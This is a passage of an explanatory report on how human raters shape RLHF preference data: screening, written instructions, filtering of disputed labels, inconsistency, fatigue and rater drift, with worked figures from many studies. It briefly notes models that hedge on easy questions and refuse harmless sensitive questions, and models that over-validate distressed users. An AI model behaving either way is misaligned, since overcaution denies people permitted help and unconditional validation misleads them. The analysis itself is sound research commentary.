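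Without any adaptation, the model's accuracy ranged from 2% for one expert to 34% for another. Fine-tuning on a few of each expert's own scores raised accuracy from 9% to 46% for expert D, but only from 18% to 22% for expert E. The researchers also tried model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's internal values. They used a few scored examples with a description of the expert's background, then added the expert's stated criteria, and finally the expert's explanations of some example scores. Here are the results for two of the nine experts, with the changes in percentage points:

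| Expert | Accuracy with background only | Change with criteria added | Change with criteria and explanations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.78% | +2.03 | +1.63 |
| G | 31.67% | −13.34 | −10.00 |

Adding the expert's own criteria improved accuracy only for expert A. It lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and made no difference for the other. Most of the losses were small. Expert C's percentages are consistent with 43 test scores, in which case the loss of 2.33 points was a single score. Expert G's loss would be eight scores out of 60.

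Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. But the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so they may have described standards they worked out later. A small model might also have failed to use the longer text. Researchers could separate these explanations by collecting the criteria before the scoring and then asking another person to apply them.

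The accuracy figures also make the task look harder than it is. A model that ranked every proposal exactly as the expert did, but always scored one point higher, would have an accuracy of zero. When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, they repeated only 37.5% of their earlier scores, though that figure may be based on as few as eight scores. If that rate is typical, a model that matches an expert's scores 30% or 40% of the time does about as well as the expert would when scoring the same proposals again.

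### Criteria that resist being written down

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that no finite rubric can reconstruct an overall judgment of creative work, because a work may succeed in a way the rubric's designer never anticipated. This is much less of a problem for drug safety, where a rubric can be useful just by catching a missing warning.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much written criteria leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, along with real verdicts on them such as prizes, acceptances and upvotes. They then predicted the verdicts in two ways, either from computer checks and written criteria alone or with a model that also learned directly from the texts. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful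 one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is:

captured share = (AUC from criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the two AUCs were 0.665 (from the criteria) and 0.792, so the criteria captured 57% of the improvement over chance (0.165 of 0.292). The researchers estimated that finding more criteria would raise the first AUC only to 0.668.

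Expert selections were the easiest to capture in words, and community votes the hardest. In academic publishing, criteria captured 64% of what was predictable about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. For expert-chosen lists of the best stories, Spangher and colleagues found no gap between the criteria and the full model. So unwritten standards are not unique to expert judgment, and may be more common in the tastes of large groups. The researchers do not equate the gap with tacit knowledge, which people use but struggle to state, because it could include anything the full model learned that the criteria missed.

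This result is compatible with the business-proposal study. Spangher and colleagues mostly used algorithms to find criteria that predicted the verdicts, whereas Lin and colleagues asked experts to describe their own. It may be possible to put someone's standards into words even if that person can't. Developers might therefore learn more by deriving criteria from experts' past choices, as Lyu and colleagues did, than by interviewing the experts.

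Rubrics can also miss differences that an overall comparison picks up. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters evaluated outputs that researchers had deliberately produced at different levels of quality. Overall comparisons identified the better outputs more reliably than rubrics written by experts, and took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. On about three-quarters of the rubric criteria, outputs of different quality received the same score. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that two answers are equally good. In some of the 42% of MOOVE votes with tied harmlessness scores, the answers may have differed in safety by too little to register on a five-point scale.

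## How recruitment, instructions and filtering shape the pool

Developers usually recruit and test raters, tell them what to look for, correct some of their choices and discard part of the data before training a reward model on their comparisons. Any of these steps can change which answer wins, even if nobody's taste changes. Several also raise the agreement rates that developers report as a sign of quality, whether or not the judgments improve.

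### Two designs from 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-part screening test. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers measured how often these labels matched their own. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored out of 7, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but used their judgment to make the final choice.

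Anthropic recruited most of its raters from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed the pool. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the model and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied, on the hunch that good writers would also judge answers well. They did not select raters by how often their ratings agreed with anyone else's. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful", but otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

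Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Screening may explain some of the difference, but the two figures come from different people judging different answers, and any raters will disagree more when the answers are similar.

If people choose independently, 63% agreement means that each picks the more popular answer about three-quarters of the time, which is further from guessing than 63% sounds. Given enough comparisons, a reward model can learn which answer is more popular. Anthropic's reward models did far better than plain language models on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that its researchers had written. However, mistakes that most raters share would not average out, and Bai and colleagues report that the crowdworkers often preferred answers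 containing broken web links.

### What a screening test selects for

A test that checks whether applicants agree with the researchers can select for care, knowledge or taste. Suppose half of all applicants share the researchers' liking for short answers and agree with them on 85% of comparisons. The other half are equally careful but like longer answers, and agree on 65%. If the test has 20 comparisons and requires agreement on at least 15, 93% of the first group pass and 25% of the second. This difference in taste raises the share of people who like short answers from 50% of applicants to 79% of the pool.

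OpenAI found no sign that its screening test had made raters more alike. It hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and these raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The groups may have judged different outputs, so this doesn't show that screening increased disagreement. The unscreened raters also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 by a margin similar to that of the screened raters.

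In another check, the researchers divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for contractors whose judgments they were trained on. So InstructGPT did not simply learn the quirks of a few individuals. But the contractors were all recruited through the same two vendors for the same paid job. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Neither check could show whether ChatGPT's eventual users would choose the same answers.

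Whether agreement with researchers is a sensible test depends on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne points out that it suits a project in which raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. If raters are supposed to represent the public, the developer should expect them to disagree, and removing those who depart from the researchers' labels discards views the project was meant to collect.

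### What written instructions do

Instructions can lead raters to give the same answers even when their personal opinions differ. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), one group of raters said whether they personally found online posts hateful, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.20. A second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether posts met the criteria for hate speech, and their kappa was 0.78. A control group with little guidance reached only 0.15, so the guidelines seem to have raised agreement. The raters classified single posts, but instructions can have the same effect when raters make comparisons.

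Suppose that the instructions settle a share s of all comparisons, and that raters agree on the rest at rate a. Then:

agreement = s + (1 − s) × a

If people agree 60% of the time without instructions, instructions that settle half the comparisons raise agreement to 80%. Opposite instructions would also produce 80% agreement among the same people, but would reverse the winners in half the data. High agreement after training therefore shows that raters understood the instructions, but it is weak evidence of what they would choose as users.

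OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asked for a convincing scam email, contractors following these instructions should prefer a well-written scam to a refusal when producing training data, and the reverse in the final evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to reward humility about what is uncertain, and they suspect that this is partly why the model hedged on easy questions. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say.

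Researchers' feedback to raters can also shape the preferences that raters record. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI answered contractors' questions about awkward cases in a shared chat room, and each answer could become a rule for everyone who read it. If a researcher tells a rater that a choice was wrong, the rater learns the researcher's standard, whether the choice was a mistake or a difference of taste. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

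OpenAI generally told contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked expertise. This avoids uninformed labels, but it can leave the reward model with few examples from specialist subjects. It also works only when raters realise that a question needs expertise.

Instructions may also tell raters how to check an answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same raters work under three sets of conditions, using a different but similar batch of comparisons each time. They then added each batch to the training data of an existing reward model and measured its average score on several tests:

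| What raters had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for that comparison | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a full checking procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The batches differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.7-point benefit of the guidelines could be mostly chance. The further gain of 2.1 points from tools and checking is less likely to be chance. It suggests that how raters work can matter a good deal even when the raters stay the same, although some of the gain may come from the language models' judgment rather than the raters'. Liu and colleagues forbade raters to rely entirely on a model and required them to use a search engine for factual claims.

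A language model drafted the guidelines in that experiment. When experts write the criteria instead, as in *PRBench*, their knowledge and omissions can affect many labels without the experts judging every answer. If lay raters then agree on which criteria an answer meets, they agree on how to apply the experts' standard, whether or not they share it.

### Specialist pools

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built with specialist raters. NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons with help from over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters judged each pair independently and explained their choices in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models.

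The dataset has four parts with different entry requirements. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each part and measured how often it picked the correct answer in two tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench:

| Part | Requirement | Comparisons | Weighted kappa | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No specialist requirement | 18,638 | 0.896 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
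| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 0.894 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | Software engineering work | 8,857 | 0.897 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | 8,063 | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The raters with science degrees agreed with each other no more than the general raters did. The reward model trained on their comparisons did slightly better than the general raters' model on one test and slightly worse on the other. It had only about a quarter as many comparisons, so each one may have been more informative. But the two groups also judged different questions, so the effect of the raters' knowledge can't be separated from the effect of the material they saw.

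The instructions probably influenced the result for code more than the raters' experience did. NVIDIA asked these raters to consider comments and coding style as well as the usual criteria. The resulting reward model scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's easy items, where the correct answer is also the longer or more heavily formatted one, but 52.2% on the hard items, where the wrong answer is. Wang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on style explains the model's weak results on coding tests scored only on correctness. The same preference could be useful in real software, which other people have to read and maintain.

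The vendor may also affect how strongly raters state their preferences. Scale AI supplied the raters for the first three parts, who most often judged one answer "better". Translated, a translation company, supplied the multilingual raters, whose verdicts clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, though the multilingual questions may also have been easier.

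The reward models also differed in their sensitivity to answer length. Making the wrong answer longer reduced accuracy from 84.6% to 59.8% for a model trained on the three English parts, but only from 84.7% to 78.3% for the multilingual model. Different vendors, instructions or questions could each have caused this difference.

Some developers have moved towards specialists. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data. That September, xAI dismissed at least 500 people from the team that helped develop its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* quotes the company's email to staff: "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". xAI announced at the same time that it would expand its specialist tutor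 team tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance.

The expansion may not have lasted. Miller (2026) reports in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* that by June 2026 xAI had paused hiring specialists to train Grok. One company's staffing is also weak evidence about preference data in general, because tutors may write answers as well as compare them.

### Removing disputed comparisons

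The kappas in HelpSteer3-Preference are much higher than the 0.27 for MultiPref. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, the removal of raters who performed poorly, and a filter applied to the finished labels. Raters used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each comparison, the researchers kept the three labels that were closest together. They dropped the comparison if even these three labels differed by more than two points.

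This filter could produce high agreement almost by itself. If three raters chose among the six points at random, they could produce 216 combinations of labels. The filter would keep 60 of these, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. With five random raters, at least three always choose the same side of the scale, so the filter drops nothing and kappa is roughly 0.88. (If −1 and 1 count as neighbouring points, the figures are 0.76 and 0.82.) The real kappas ranged from 0.857 to 0.897.

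NVIDIA's raters were not clicking at random, because their judgments produced better reward models than several earlier datasets did. But the kappas are not evidence of this, and agreement measured before filtering would be far more informative.

The filter can also discard labels from raters who noticed an error. Suppose three of five raters prefer the dangerous answer about ibuprofen and label the comparison −2, while the other two know about the interaction, prefer the answer with the warning, and label it 2. Without the filter, the five labels would average −0.4, which rounds to a tie, and Wang and colleagues did not train reward models on ties. But the filter discards the two informed labels as outliers, so the dangerous answer enters the training data as the clear winner.

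Anthropic's 2022 project kept only comparisons in which the rater had expressed more than the weakest available preference. This filter removes many choices about which raters had little opinion, but it leaves in confident mistakes and may favour raters who express themselves strongly.

Filtering out disputed comparisons makes the most sense when the dispute comes from the comparison itself, such as when the question is ambiguous. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disputes arise this way, using 720 items from Anthropic's dataset. They gave 33 computer science graduate students an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions. Two students judged each item twice, once by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two answers directly.

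Neither format produced clearly better agreement between students. Two students favoured the same answer, or both had no preference, in 54% of cases when Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from the separate scores and in 59% when the students compared the answers directly. A student's own preferences in the two formats matched only 60% of the time. The weighted kappa was somewhat higher within a student (0.50) than between students (0.38 and 0.40), so individual preferences carried over to some extent.

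The two students also disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the students' labels differed by at least three points. The overlap between the ambiguous items in each format was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets and unrelated sets of this size would score roughly 0.1 to 0.15. Dropping the ambiguous items raised the weighted kappa for direct comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72, but the same filter would have kept most of those items in the other format.

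Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format and the choice of annotators than on the items. But the students never repeated the task in the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could account for some of the apparent effect of format. The annotators were students and small language models (up to 8 billion parameters), so the experiment doesn't show how much disagreement would change if experts replaced lay raters.

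### Hurried raters and raters without an opinion

Developers also try to remove raters whose choices mean little. Such choices can come from low effort, and the way raters are paid can affect how much effort they make. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid by the task. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

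Even a careful rater may have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same survey questions correlated only weakly over time. Many seemed to have answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Other survey researchers found that offering a "don't know" option changed the results greatly, and a forced choice between two answers has no such option.

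Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scoring by the same person in PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers during conversations. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They found 136 pairs of near-duplicate cases in which one person's scores differed by at least 15 points. The answers were identical in only 65 of these pairs, and came from the same model in 44.

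The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion, 14 reflected an opinion formed on the spot, and most of the rest reflected inattention or confusion. They had selected these cases for their large differences, so the cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could have an opinion about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all the greetings as reflecting no real opinion.

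### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of requests and shifted average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Both figures come from a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. Three language models sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, the researchers calculated:

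inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of that rater's scores

A rater who scores every self-harm request near 90 and every privacy request near 30 has a ratio close to 0. A rater who clicks at random has a ratio of about 1, because their scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13 points higher than those of the less consistent half. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

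The 18.6% comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% may combine both counts, in which case removing the less consistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. Drawing from a random half would presumably have changed some verdicts too, so the comparison should include that baseline.

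Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency is more than symmetrical noise, since inconsistent raters were systematically more lenient. But random clicks can look lenient because they average about 50. If attentive raters average 65, people who click at random will appear 15 points more tolerant, even if they have no view about harm.

Careful raters can also look inconsistent on this measure. A rater who, in every theme, gives 90 to requests for dangerous instructions and 10 to requests for safety information would have a ratio of about 1, just like the random clicker, even though they would give the same scores again tomorrow. A stricter rater who reacts only to the topic would have a ratio near 0. Filtering by this measure would keep the stricter rater and remove the one who read the details, which would raise the average harm score and could teach a model to refuse harmless questions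 about sensitive topics.

Some raters were inconsistent in ways that are hard to defend. One gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, though the requests differed mainly in wording. For pairs of requests that a researcher considered equivalent, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. The data therefore probably contain noise as well as careful judgment, and the ratio does not separate the two.

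Demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted a rater's inconsistency, so there is little sign that the filter would remove a particular social group. Developers also can't use those traits to screen out inconsistent applicants. The ratios varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

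Repeating some comparisons would test this more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making repeats 5% to 8% of each rater's work and recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They suggest placing at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably showing it in a different session, which also makes fatigue a less likely explanation for a changed answer. In their example, the repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project.

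Showing each rater 20 pairs a second time is enough to catch most people who click at random, but not to rank the others by consistency. If a rater must make the same choice both times on at least 14 of the 20 pairs, about 6% of random clickers pass, while 9% of raters who would normally repeat 80% of their choices fail. A developer could instead keep everyone and give less weight to inconsistent raters, but with so few repeats the weights would be rough.

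## How raters change with time and experience

Showing raters the same pairs twice can reveal who is inconsistent, but careful raters' judgments may also change. Over hours or months of work, a rater's judgments of comparable answers can move steadily in one direction, which is called rater drift. If many raters drift the same way, averaging their judgments doesn't remove the drift.

No public study appears to follow paid preference raters through months of work. The closest evidence comes from volunteers who vote on chatbots' answers, people who label images or tweets, and a panel of chatbot users whom researchers questioned twice, two years apart.

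### Four processes and their traces

As new raters learn the task, they should more often make the same choice when they see the same item again. Their agreement with answers that experts have checked should rise quickly and then level off, and both improvements should last after a night's sleep.

Fatigue acts over a shorter period, so accuracy and consistency would fall during a long session and recover after a break. A tired rater might also keep choosing the response on the same side.

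Raters' standards can also change because models improve. An explanation that seemed impressive in 2023 may look thin to someone who has since used better models. Scores for the same answers would then fall over months, and new recruits who had used better models elsewhere would also give low scores.

Raters may also adopt their employer's criteria. A rater whose supervisor keeps marking down medical answers that lack a caution may come to like cautious answers. This change would affect the points that the instructions cover, often after feedback or new instructions. Raters at a company with different instructions would not show it.

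Raters move closer to the developer's own labels both when they adopt the criteria and when they learn the task, so agreement with those labels doesn't show which has happened. One way to find out is to ask raters for two choices on each pair, one following the instructions and one for the response they would prefer as users. If only the first kind of choice changes, the raters have learned to apply a rule, but if the second changes as well, their own preferences have shifted and they are less useful as stand-ins for the public.

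### Why stricter raters may still make the same choices

Exam boards face a similar problem, because a candidate's mark depends partly on who did the marking. Researchers in educational testing often use the many-facet Rasch model, which *DRIVE-T* (2025) describes in terms of the examinee's proficiency, the difficulty of the task and the severity of the rater. Severity means how low a rater's scores run in general. The standard model treats it as fixed, but it can also vary over time:

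log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − β − α(t) − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, θ is the examinee's proficiency, β is the difficulty of the task, α(t) is the rater's severity at time t, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of earning score k instead of the score below it. If the other terms add up to 1, a rater with a severity of 0 who is deciding between the two scores gives the higher one 73% of the time. If severity rises to 1, the figure falls to 50% for the same work.

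When a rater compares two answers side by side, the same severity applies to both and cancels:

(r_A − α) − (r_B − α) = r_A − r_B

A change in what the rater values does not cancel. Suppose a rater gives the short answer about ibuprofen 2 points for its warning, and gives the long, friendly answer 0.5 points for each of its three paragraphs. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these results:

| Rater | Long answer | Answer with warning | Warning chosen |
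|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1.5 | 2.0 | 62% |
| One point stricter about everything | 0.5 | 1.0 | 62% |
| Gives 0.9 points per paragraph | 2.7 | 2.0 | 33% |

The stricter rater's scores have changed a lot but produce the same preference data. The rater who has started to care more about length now usually chooses the dangerous answer, even though their average score has changed less.

Raters can also become worse at telling answers apart. If fatigue halves the original difference from 0.5 to 0.25, the rater chooses the warning 56% of the time, so the data are noisier but still favor the warning. The standard Rasch model can't represent this, because it treats all raters as equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) presents a model in which a rater's ability to discriminate can change gradually over a sequence of ratings,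 and each rating can depend on the quality of the work the rater judged just before.

Severity matters again when raters judge the two answers separately. If a rater scores one answer in January and becomes a point stricter before scoring the other in June, comparing the scores favours the January answer. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have the same weakness.

### Stricter votes on Chatbot Arena

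Chatbot Arena collects both kinds of judgment, because visitors can pick the better answer, call a tie or vote that both answers are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions that companies publish as fixed. The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

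Chen and colleagues also compared returning voters with their earlier selves, to check whether the site had simply attracted more demanding visitors. Among 24,508 network addresses that voted over a period of at least a month, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers became harsher too, with an address's first vote 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that it first appeared. Practice on the site therefore can't explain the whole change. Many people had probably become used to better models elsewhere, though the records don't cover what else they used.

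Visitors did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, which suggests that their standards changed slowly. Over the whole period, those standards rose about as fast as the models improved. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes at the start of the period and 20.6% at the end.

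Choices between two answers were much more stable. In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes, rejections of both answers rose by about 14 points. Over the same months, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner did not change (95% interval −1.9 to 1.9 points), as we would expect if raters' severity cancels when they compare two answers. That share fell by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, but few people voted in those early months, and they compared only a small set of models.

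Voters' tastes, such as a liking for long answers, can change while the share stays constant, because gains and losses can cancel out, as in the MultiPref rankings. A better test would track how often the longer answer wins when the same two models are compared. Researchers could run this test because the public records include the length of every answer.

As voters became harsher, they rejected both answers more often and picked a winner less often, while the share of ties stayed the same. A developer who trains only on votes with a winner would therefore lose more and more comparisons between two disappointing answers, even if voters' other choices were unaffected.

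The votes alone don't show whether voters raised their standards or read more closely, because a voter who has learned to spot invented facts would also reject more answers. But if voters had become better at spotting errors, the stronger model should have won more often, and in 2024 it didn't. Visitors may also have asked harder questions over time. The rise was nearly as large after adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions, and it was still 1.30 points a month for easy questions in English. The records don't include the questions themselves, so these checks could have missed some change in difficulty.

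### Fatigue and falling agreement

Direct evidence on fatigue comes from tasks simpler than comparing answers. For CIFAR-10H, a set of image labels, 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, compared the two halves of each session and found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Nine of them had passed the attention checks. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images don't explain the declines.

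The workers' accuracy changed in different ways. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then declined sharply. Another's accuracy dropped to about 15% somewhere between images 100 and 120, then returned to its original level. A third improved over the first images, stayed almost perfect for most of the session and declined in the second half. Averaging the three would hide both the third worker's early improvement and the second's temporary drop.

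But these 18 people were only 0.7% of the workers, so big declines were rare over 200 images. Chance alone would have produced one or two falls this large if everyone had stayed at the average accuracy of 94.9%, and it would produce more among less accurate workers. Comparing two long medical answers takes more effort than recognising a cat, so preference raters may tire sooner, but image labels can't show how much sooner.

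Expertise doesn't seem to prevent fatigue. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Another study, of 117,402 radiology reports, found that trainees' drafts differed more from the final versions as the day went on, with some recovery around midday. These effects may be modest in practice. When Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist who followed the trainees' pattern at realistic levels of accuracy, the changes were too small to affect which cases an AI system should hand over, so they had to exaggerate the changes to test their method.

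In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) asked three students, all native speakers of Setswana, to label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets over a period of weeks, mainly as positive, negative or neutral. The students' agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Their average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, though the trend was clear for only two of the three students.

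Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But a change in how often a student uses each label would also lengthen the runs. If each label is independent of the one before, then:

average run length = 1 / (1 − Σp²)

where p is the share of each label and Σ adds up the squares of these shares. In the finished dataset, 43% of the tweets were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.62. If a student became readier to call a tweet neutral and the shares shifted to 60%, 25% and 15%, the average would rise to 1.80 without any loss of attention. The students disagreed far more often about negative and neutral tweets than about any other combination, so a changing standard is a realistic alternative.

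The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day passed between the first label and the last. How fast they worked made no clear difference. Drift could explain the lower agreement, because people who label a tweet weeks apart may have changed between labels. But the long gaps mostly occurred in later batches, around deadlines and tests, so busy students may have paid less attention. The high agreement within a minute might also mean that the students sat together and talked, although they could not see each other's labels.

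Agreement between raters is a poor measure of drift. A drop in agreement doesn't show which rater has changed. If all three students had become more likely to label tweets neutral, and at the same rate, their agreement could have stayed high while the labels changed.

### Stated preferences after two years of AI use

Experience with AI might change what people want from it even if they never work as raters. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 people from 52 countries who had scored chatbots' answers for PRISM in 2023. By September 2025, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%.

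In 2023, each participant wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own statements, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

This is good evidence that few people felt their wishes had changed, but weak evidence about how they would choose between answers. People may be reluctant to disown their own words. A general statement can also remain true after a person's taste changes. Someone who asked for clear answers in 2023 may still want them but now find a page of bullet points unclear. Given the chance, 46.8% of participants edited their statements. Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, but they averaged 121 characters, about the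 length of a sentence, in statements of two to five sentences.

A stronger test would have some participants write a new statement without seeing the old one, or rescore pairs of answers they had scored in 2023. In the 2025 experiment, which mainly compared ways of adapting a model to its users, people judged new conversations.

These results are compatible with the votes on Chatbot Arena, because people can want the same qualities as before while holding answers to a higher standard. But neither group rated answers as a job, so the data can't show whether months of corrections from an employer change a person's preferences.

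### The hypothesis of rater state bias

Paid raters may also face sustained stress or distressing material that volunteers rarely encounter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that these conditions could lead raters to prefer answers that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, offer unconditional validation and delay practical advice. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and they claim no direct evidence that it has affected preference data.

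If strained raters favor validating answers, the effect could survive averaging. Suppose a fraction f of judgments comes from strained raters, whose probability of choosing the validating answer is δ higher than usual. The validating answer's overall share of choices then rises by f × δ. With illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the reward model scores the validating answer 0.12 higher.

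Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose five tests. The most direct would check whether raters' preference for validating answers grows with their total exposure to distressing content, but this requires companies' private records. The other four examine the answers of finished models, for example by checking whether models are especially validating towards distressed users but behave normally on neutral questions. A positive result would be weak evidence about raters because, as they acknowledge, a company may have deliberately trained its model to comfort people in distress.

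Even company records could mislead if the raters who see the most distressing content also receive different instructions. A company could avoid this by randomising the order of the distressing and neutral work already assigned to each rater, and giving everyone the same comparisons in between. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after researchers accounted for the topic, the model version and any changes to the instructions.

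### Detecting drift with anchor items

Developers can look for drift with anchor items, which are fixed pairs of answers repeated across batches. Because the question and answers stay the same, a systematic change in the choices must come from the raters or their working conditions. The direction of the changes helps to distinguish drift from inconsistency. If a rater reverses ten choices and all ten reversals favour the longer answer, the rater has probably started to give more weight to length. If only five do, the rater is probably just inconsistent.

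Even without drift, raters often contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when their first preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. If each person has a usual choice for every pair, 68% agreement means they pick it about 80% of the time. A developer who finds 68% agreement after six months therefore has no evidence of drift.

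With this much noise, drift in a single rater is hard to detect. Suppose a developer measures how often a rater chooses the longer answer in 20 anchor pairs. Between two rounds, chance alone could easily change that rate by as much as 25 percentage points. The equivalent change for the average of 50 such raters is about 3.5 points. Anchor pairs are therefore much better for detecting drift shared by a whole pool than drift in one rater.

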